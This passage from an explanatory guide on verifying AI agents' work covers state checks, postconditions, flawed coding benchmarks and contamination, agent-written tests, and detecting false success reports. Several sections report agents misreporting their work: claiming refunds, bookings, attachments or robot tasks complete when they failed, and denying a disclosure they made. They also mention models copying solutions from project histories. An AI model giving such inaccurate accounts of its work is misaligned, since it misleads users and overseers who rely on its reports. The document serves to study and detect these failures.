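An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies, which reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If four checks each wrongly rejected 2% of good work independently, together they would reject about 8% of it (1 − 0.98⁴). In tasks with behavioural instructions, 30.6% of the failed attempts had passed every check on the database and the final response, and failed only because the agent broke an instruction. The task writers had chosen instructions that a strong model tended to break, so this share may be lower in ordinary use.

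### Checking a state by running it

For some tasks, no query can show whether the final state is right. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents get a research paper, its code and a blank cloud machine, and must install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. The software might crash even if every expected file is in place, so the check runs a short version of the experiment on the machine the agent leaves behind.

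The check has two layers, both hidden from the agent. The first scans the logs for common failures such as missing software, crashes and running out of memory. If it finds none, the second looks for evidence specific to the task. For example, one paper introduced AdaLoRA, a method that adapts a language model by training a small number of added parameters and decides during training where to put them. The second layer for AdaLoRA trains a model on 64 examples for three steps and requires new, non-empty output files. One of these must be the file that records where the parameters went, so an installation fails if it can load the library but not run the method.

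Wang and colleagues also wrote a reference installation for each of the 51 tasks, and all 51 passed on a fresh machine. This shows that each check accepts at least one correct installation, but a check might still reject others that put their output elsewhere. To reduce these false rejects, the instructions specify the folder layout and the checks look in alternative locations. To find false accepts, a developer would also need to run the checks on installations known to be broken.

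Wang and colleagues tested five models, which passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after running its own test that was easier than the paper's experiment.

### Postcondition checks during a run

In production, the harness can check whether each action had its intended effect, even without a reference solution to compare with. It can do this with a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true after an action if the action worked. For the kettle refund, the postcondition could be "order A-5571 has one refund, of $40, for the kettle, to the original card".

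In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) test postconditions, the conditions that should hold after a tool call, with queries that return true, false or unknown. The queries only read data, so repeating them is harmless. They help because a tool's reply can differ from what happened. A call may take effect even though its reply is lost, or a system may report success after making only part of a change. However, a query can miss a record that already exists, because many systems keep several copies of their data and update them at different times.

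Suppose the harness waits 10 seconds for a reply to the refund call. The payment system pays the $40 after 8 seconds, but the reply never arrives. New refunds can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the records the harness can query.

1. After 10 seconds, the harness registers a timeout. If the agent simply tries again, the customer receives $80.
2. After 12 seconds, a query finds no refund. Returning "false" here would also lead to a second payment. The right result is "unknown", because the refund may exist without being visible yet.
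3. After 45 seconds, another query finds the refund and returns "true". The harness reports success to the model, and the customer receives $40.

If the query after 45 seconds had found nothing, the result would be "false" and the agent could reasonably try again. But the original call might still be waiting in the payment system. To prevent a second payment, the harness can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same whenever it repeats a call. A payment system that supports these keys pays only once per key.

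In the procedure that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use, the harness counts a result as a failure if it is still unknown after the last permitted attempt. For a refund, this could mislead the agent, since the money may already have been sent. Passing the case to a person would be safer.

They tested the procedure in 300 simulated runs with a small Gemini model. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Software injected timeouts, delays, partial changes and conflicts. The chance of a timeout rose from 5% at the low fault level to 35% at the high one. One version of the agent retried immediately after an unclear result, while the other checked the postcondition first.

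| Task | Fault level | Runs with a repeated action: retry at once | Runs with a repeated action: check first | Successful runs: retry at once | Successful runs: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
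| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first clearly reduced repeated actions, though each percentage comes from only 25 runs. At the low and medium levels of the customer task, the reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favors the new method, because the other agent's prompt instructed it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

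A separate experiment on the customer task compared three versions of the agent. The agent repeated actions in about 42% of runs when it retried immediately, 28% when it checked first and retried only if necessary, and 20% when it checked but never retried. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, and each retry gives the agent another chance to repeat an action.

The customer task also gives an example of a loose assertion, because the paper's formal success condition tests the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages. This would explain how the agent that checked first succeeded in every run at the high fault level but still repeated an action in 20% of them.

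### Grading the result or the path

A state check alone would miss a refund agent that skipped the identity check. A developer could instead grade the agent's path, the steps in the transcript. Anthropic advises against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex coding tasks. The banking check that failed every valid solution because of one harmless query was this kind of rigid path check.

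Cao and colleagues found that grading only the result can miss many of an agent's mistakes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and had a model read the transcripts of the successful trials. It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful trials, depending on the agent's model and the tasks, failed at least one of these six checks. When these trials no longer counted as successes, Mistral's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead.

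Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the model flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This check measures false alarms, but not violations the model missed. Advani separates these cases from false successes.

Many of the violations were errors in what the agent said. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The trial passed because the database had not changed, yet the colleague could have paid her compensation she was not owed. In another trial, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. Actions or decisions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline tasks. The headline figure is therefore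 stronger evidence for checking the conversation than for requiring a fixed series of steps.

The figure also counts every violation equally, although some are more serious than others. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) use software that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check transcripts against them. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 τ²-bench trials where it had a perfect score. But its most common violation across all its trials was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not harm anyone. Another model, o4-mini, skipped required authentication seven times, which could let a stranger change someone's account.

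Grading the result makes sense when any path to it is acceptable and a harmful step would show up in the final state. This is true of much research and programming work, where the order in which an agent reads files rarely matters. Grading the path is necessary when a rule applies to the path itself, such as verifying identity before a refund, or when the harm leaves no trace in the database, as when an agent reads another customer's records. Anthropic's advice does not rule out grading the path, since its example of a refund task requires a call that verifies the customer's identity.

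A path check can enforce such a rule without prescribing every step. For the refund agent, code could require a successful identity check before the first refund call and ignore the order of everything else. The shop could also build the rule into its tools, as τ-bench does with some of its rules. In τ-bench, a call that uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. The refund tool could likewise return an error unless an identity check had succeeded, so the agent could not skip the check. If each refund record included the number of the identity check, a state check could later confirm that the identity check took place.

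Rules about the conversation are harder to check with code. For example, the agent may have to get the customer's explicit agreement before it sends money. Customers can agree in many different ways, so a model or a person has to read the transcript.

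## Checking code with tests

When an agent's task is to change a program, developers usually check the changed code by running tests, because reading the code may not reveal how it behaves. A test calls part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

### Fail-to-pass and regression tests

Suppose the shop's refund software refunds the whole order even when the customer returns only one item. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this bug and grades the work with two tests.

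```python
order = {"kettle": 40, "toaster": 65}

def test_one_item():
    assert refund_amount(order, ["kettle"]) == 40

def test_whole_order():
    assert refund_amount(order, ["kettle", "toaster"]) == 105
```

The old code returns 105 in both cases. `test_one_item` is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. `test_whole_order` is a regression test. It passes on the old code and must still pass after the fix, to show that refunds for whole orders still work. The agent's patch (its changes to the code) succeeds only if both tests pass.

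These tests can still accept a bad patch. Suppose the new code refunds the price of the cheapest item whenever the customer returns one item, and the whole order otherwise. Both tests pass, but a customer who returns the toaster gets $40 instead of $65.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, applies this method to real software. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, users report problems as issues and developers propose fixes as pull requests, often with new tests. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects (Wang, Pradel and Liu, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). Each task starts from an issue that the project's developers had already resolved, and their fix serves as the reference solution. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. The grading software then applies the agent's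 patch and runs tests from the developers' pull request.

Some of these tasks were unfair, because correct fixes failed the tests or the issue was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then widely reported scores on this smaller set when they released new models.

### How tests misjudge patches

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular fix, so those tests can be poor at grading other fixes. They can be too strict, check requirements missing from the task description, or cover too little. The task description can also be misleading.

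OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of an overly strict test from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check its work.

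In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests check requirements that the task description leaves out. The description covers only a bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* modulo *p* but misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. The developers' pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

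*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers too little. In a task from the web framework Django, the code must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it, although they would fail on a numeric password.

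One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark, has a misleading prompt. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by the benchmark's makers, reports that the task's instructions specify one type of object as a function's input, but the hidden test uses another. An agent can therefore fail the test by following the instructions.

Low coverage causes false accepts, whereas overly strict tests, unstated requirements and misleading prompts mostly cause false rejects. Errors in the software that runs the tests can cause either. *UTBoost* (2025) reported that SWE-bench's grading software parsed some test logs incorrectly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, reports that correcting these errors changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. Even when the tests and software work properly, maintainers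 may reject a patch that passes, as the section on human review describes.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

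Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks and checked unstated requirements in 18.8%, while the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were tasks that a model often failed. An unfair test makes a model fail, so this selection also favored tasks with unfair tests. The rate of such flaws is probably lower among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

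The audit shows that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was close to that. The audit was poorly suited to finding tests that cover too little, because such tests make a task easier and o3 would have been more likely to solve it every time.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited nearly all of SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training agents. Two AI models looked for tests that reject valid fixes. To count a task as flawed, the models had to write an alternative fix and run the tests to show that it failed. They found flaws in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and models from two companies confirmed 963 of these. The test runs prove that the alternative fixes fail, but only the models judged whether those fixes were reasonable.

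### Solutions in the training data

A model may also pass a test because it learned the answer during training, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, and many AI companies train models on the same projects.

OpenAI noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was added in 4.1).

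OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns in which to get the other model to reproduce details of the task. Another model checked the strongest examples to make sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for a Django task after seeing a fragment of the issue.
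- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another issue and its fix when given only the task's identifier.

This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on, because the training gave them requirements that the task description left out. Flawed tests can therefore favour contaminated models. For example, a model that has memorised the name `get_annotation` can pass the pylint test, which a better programmer who has never seen the name would probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same.

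Weak tests and memorised solutions need separate remedies, as Wu and colleagues point out. A new task can still have weak tests, and a model that has memorised a solution can pass even good tests. Some benchmarks limit memorisation by using only tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. A lower score on these newer tasks doesn't by itself prove that the model had memorised the older ones, because the newer tasks may be harder.

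### SWE-Bench Pro and its revision

In the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, with written requirements added to each issue. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of tasks in a coding benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, agents investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. The engineers judged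 that the main problem was tests covering too little for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

These are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

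The benchmark's makers published their revision in October 2026. It cites OpenAI's estimate and changes even more tasks. Dan and colleagues had AI models search for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing what the models flagged. After a final review of the whole set, they had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
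| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests cover too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total is 66% of the original benchmark, but about half of these tasks had faults only in the grading software or environment. The first four rows add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, used a stricter standard and removed only the 113 tasks for which an auditor had published specific evidence of a flaw.

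The engineers corrected instructions rather than rewriting tests to match them. In one task, the instructions told the agent to use a directory's name as the name of an application. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The engineers added an instruction to remove the extension. No agent had solved this task in the earlier runs, but all five that tried the revised version solved it.

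The makers kept a correction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a fix from the new instructions that passed the hidden tests. They also confirmed that, for every task, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, use a similar standard. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a known-correct solution should run reliably within the benchmark's limits. But checking only the reference solution and an empty patch would not catch the problem with the pylint test, which accepts the first and rejects the second. An independently written fix is more likely to expose it.

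Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks on the revised benchmark. The score doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs, because the models and the selection of tasks had changed too. The revision blocks several ways for agents to pass without solving the task, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule out memorised solutions.

### How many accepted patches fail stronger tests

Developers can find false accepts by running more tests on patches that have already passed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 68 of the patches failed.

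The researchers then had a model write tests that gave different results on the agent's patch and the reference solution, and it succeeded for 260 patches. The issue may permit both behaviours, so a difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Counting only clear errors, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

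Yu and colleagues used a model to strengthen the tests in three steps. It first wrote additional tests for each task, then wrote more for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run. Finally, it wrote faulty patches that passed the original tests, and wrote tests to reject those that also passed the new ones. After the first step, the tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks. The second step raised that number to 198, and the third raised it to 251. Tests can run every line of a patch and still miss a fault. In the refund example, the two tests run all the code in the cheapest-item patch, but neither returns only the toaster.

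The table compares these results. *UTBoost* also used a model to add tests, and the figure for it comes from Yu and colleagues' comparison.

| Additional check on SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches examined | Patches rejected or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*'s added tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Strengthened tests (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
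| Any difference from the reference solution (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |

With Yu and colleagues' tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. If the new tests are right, 19.8% of the previously accepted patches were wrong. But stronger tests, like stricter state checks, can also reject correct work. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details specific to the reference solution, and the researchers had to correct those tests. Excluding these tasks lowers the share of accepted patches that the new tests reject to 15.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

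### Property-based tests and mutation testing

Each of the shop's two tests uses one order and one expected answer. In a property-based test, the developer writes a rule that should hold for any input, and software checks it on many generated examples. For refunds, the rule could be that refunding every item separately gives the same total as refunding the whole order. The cheapest-item patch breaks this rule because it refunds $40 twice, for a total of $80, when the order cost $105. The rule would still miss code that swapped the two prices, because the total would be the same.

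*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test, both written by Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 small programs with known faults. Each kind found faults in 11 programs, and together they found faults in 13. The programs were reference solutions from HumanEval, an older coding benchmark. 21 of its 164 reference solutions had failed a larger set of tests, so reference solutions can be wrong.

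Property-based tests have also found faults in widely used software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two AI systems to write these tests for ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23.

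Mutation testing measures how good tests are. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the tests reject. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed in SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's hidden tests rejected 77.1% of them. Tests that the agents had written or edited caught another 5.2% that the hidden tests and the project's existing tests both missed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so even perfect tests may not reach 100%.

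### Tests that agents write

Agents often write their own tests while they work. These tests are often weak, which matters if developers use them to decide which patches to accept. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes email. The tests still passed after researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returned 0, because GPT-5.4 had chosen a case with nothing to process, where 0 was the right answer. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests from descriptions of 165 applications. The best agent's tests caught just over half of the faulty versions, each of which broke one requirement.

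Agents' tests also reject many correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches already labelled correct or incorrect using the official tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution in 59.3% of tasks, but they also classified every other patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. No other agent exceeded 9.2%.

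Some of these disagreements may be due to flaws in the official tests. In a task for the web server Caddy, the official tests rejected a patch for putting addresses in the wrong order, but GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted it. GPT-5.6-sol's tests also rejected a correct patch because it didn't produce an error message when a setting was empty. The issue specified neither the order nor the error message.

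Writing more tests may not help an agent solve more tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed four models' prompts to encourage or discourage writing new test files. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote tests with its usual prompt and solved 359 of 500 tasks. It solved the same number when asked to write tests. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write tests, but used 49% fewer input tokens. None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, though the study could not rule out a loss of several percentage points. The agents' test files contained more commands that print a value than commands that check one, so agents may write tests partly to see how the code behaves.

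Passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent's work is right once the agent has used that test to revise it. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents revised their patches using tests that a model had written. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 50 to 64, or from 21.8% to 25.5% of those that passed. A developer who lets an agent revise its code this way should keep some tests hidden from the agent until it has finished.

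## The agent's own report and agreement between answers

Tests and state checks need something besides the agent's output, such as a program to run or a database to query. A developer who has neither can still check the agent's final message, its transcript, and the answers it gives when run again or asked to review its work. These checks need no reference solution, but the agent can make the same mistake in its report, second answer and review as in the original work.

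### How often agents report success falsely

The simplest check of this kind is to accept the work whenever the agent reports that it has finished. This check passes every false report of success, so its value depends on how common these are. Advani counted them in public records of two benchmarks. The larger set had 9,876 trials of τ²-bench by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these trials, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's own grading.

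Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. If the agent said it had completed a refund or booking, the trial counted as a false success. If it said it couldn't help, or passed the customer to a person, the trial counted as an honest failure. About a fifth of the messages were ambiguous. In a sample of 200 trials, sorting by hand matched these labels 91.5% of the time.

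| τ²-bench tasks | Trials | Failed trials | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 11% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The last column is much lower than the one before it because these agents usually succeeded.

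The second benchmark, AppWorld, has tasks in simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success", as well as trials that ended without a status. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed trials. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

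On τ²-bench, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The figure for the telephone company may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can look at the phone and tell the agent that it still has no service. Other differences could also explain it, since one set of tasks had only 15 false successes.

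False reports seem to result mostly from failure. For each failed trial in command-line coding tasks, *Failure as a Process* (2026) located the step after which the agent could no longer recover. When agents fabricated a success, they began at or after that step in 84% of cases. Only 18% of the failed trials ended soon after that step, so agents usually kept working on a task they could no longer complete.

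### Detecting false success from the transcript

Advani also tested whether automated methods could find the false successes without access to the database. Each method scored every trial by how suspicious it looked. Advani compared the methods by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

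No combination of five model judges and five prompts scored above 0.65 on the transcripts. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion, and they rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes.

A much simpler classifier did better. It counted the words and word pairs in each transcript, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and learned from labelled trials which ones accompany false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani had used wording to label the trials, so the classifier might merely have relearned the labelling rule, but it did almost as well when Advani trained it on transcripts without the final message.

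A similar classifier, which used the sequence of calls to the apps instead of words, reached 0.95 on AppWorld. This result is less useful than it looks because all the AppWorld trials in the set had failed. The classifier only had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures, and the status the agent writes already shows that difference.

On τ²-bench, the classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of trials, and half of its flags were wrong. About 7% of the trials were false successes, so in 1,000 trials it would flag 100 and find about 50 of the 70 false successes. Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate, but the two figures are not comparable. Nearly half of the judge's test trials were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10%. The classifier still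 has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes.

The classifier also needs examples from the business that uses it. When Advani trained it on airline trials and tested it on shop trials, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or less. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought a simple version back up to 0.79 to 0.83. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases. The study has a single author, and its judges are all old models by now, so current ones might do better. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which trials to examine further. The shop could use it this way and look up the refund record for every flagged trial.

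### Comparing the report with the tool results

A more direct check is to compare each claim in the agent's report with the transcript. Suppose the refund agent ends with "I've refunded $40 to your card." The checker looks in the transcript for a call that refunds $40 to that card, then reads the payment system's reply. If the reply confirms the refund, the transcript supports the claim. If the reply is an error, or the agent never made the call, the checker flags the trial. Code can do this when the agent reports in fixed fields, but free text needs a model or a person.

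In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea describe several failures that such a check would catch. In one trial, an agent was booking flights through a web browser:

1. The agent clicked the button to pay. The browser tool replied that the agent should take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited.
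2. It then reported a dialog box confirming the payment. No tool result contained one, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.
3. It clicked again, skipped the snapshot again, and reported a page of reservation details that no tool had returned.
4. It added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete.

The calendar entries could then be mistaken for independent evidence of a booking, although the agent had created them from its own unsupported claim. In another trial, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, but the tool call that sent the email included no attachment. A model judge that read the tool calls caught the false claim. The judge had a written list of specific requirements to check, which may be why it did better than the judges in Advani's study.

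The comparison can also cover the agent's claims about what it did not do. One refund agent noted that it must not reveal the shop's internal risk flags to the customer, sent her a message that listed them, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

Robot agents also falsely report success, even when their own cameras show the failure. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 tasks with simulated robot arms to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and to Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. A separate program scored the physical result. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed trials and Codex in 70.9%. Of all completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

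For 23 of the tasks, the researchers then gave a judge model only the last images the agent had received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same model with a fresh context, so the model could interpret the images. The agents made most of their false claims without taking a final look at the scene. These percentages cover only false claims, so they do not measure how often the judge would reject a finished task.

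Checking each grasp and placement did not stop the agent from claiming completion when it had failed. Without such checks, it claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed trials. It did so in 13 of 16 when the software reported failed actions to it, and in 15 of 20 when the software also retried them. A robot can carry out each action and still fail the task. In a test with a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and wrongly declared the task complete.

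Comparing a report with the tool results has a similar gap. If the agent refunds the $65 toaster and tells the customer so, the report matches the transcript even if that was the wrong refund. The comparison also misses any error in the tool's reply, which only a check of the outcome can expose.

### Taking a majority vote

A developer can also run the agent several times and see whether the answers agree. The usual method, called self-consistency or majority voting, is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original result, in which voting over 40 answers raised an early Google model's score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

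Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. With two possible answers and independent attempts, a majority of five is right 84% of the time if each attempt is right 70% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 30% of the time. Voting can still pick the right answer when a model is usually wrong if its wrong answers are all different, which is more likely for a calculation than for a choice between two options.

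When an agent takes actions, the harness has to collect the proposed actions without carrying them out, because five live trials could issue five refunds. It then has to compare them as structured data, since an exact text comparison would treat two calls for the same refund as different if their fields were in a different order.

*STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible method. The software turns each JSON output into a tree whose branches are fields and whose leaves are values. It then finds the best match between the fields of two trees, whatever their order. Numbers must match exactly, while text can match by meaning. The result is a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of outputs. For *n* outputs, the average similarity is

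*C* = 2 ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) × (sum of the similarities of all pairs).

Suppose the agent proposes refunding the kettle for $40 in four trials and the toaster for $65 in a fifth, all with the same order number and payment method. Six of the ten pairs are identical. The other four match on two of four fields, so counting matching fields gives each a similarity of 0.5. The average is 0.8, which looks high for calls that differ on what to refund. The shop should therefore compare the item and the amount separately and allow variation only in fields such as a written explanation. According to *Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a competing method, STED returns a single number and has no settings for individual fields.

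Wang and colleagues also define a final consistency score, based on how much the similarities vary instead of how high they are. By their formula, outputs that all differ from one another to the same degree would score a perfect 1, so a developer should also look at the average similarity. STED also treats `userName` and `user_name` as equivalent, but a tool that accepts one may reject the other, so schema validation is still necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most consistent of the six models tested, but all six are now old, and the scores don't measure whether the outputs were correct.

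### When every answer contains the same mistake

Suppose a customer writes "It arrived broken and won't heat up" without naming the item. The kettle is broken, but the order record includes a courier's note about a dent in the toaster's box. The shop runs the agent five times, and each time it reads the note and proposes refunding $65 for the toaster to the original card. All five calls are identical, so the vote is unanimous and the average similarity is 1, but the refund is for the wrong item.

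These mistakes are not independent, because the same model reads the same note in every trial. If they were independent, five of them would be very unlikely. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 orders contain something that misleads every trial, and that on the other 980 orders each trial independently has a 95% chance of choosing the right item.

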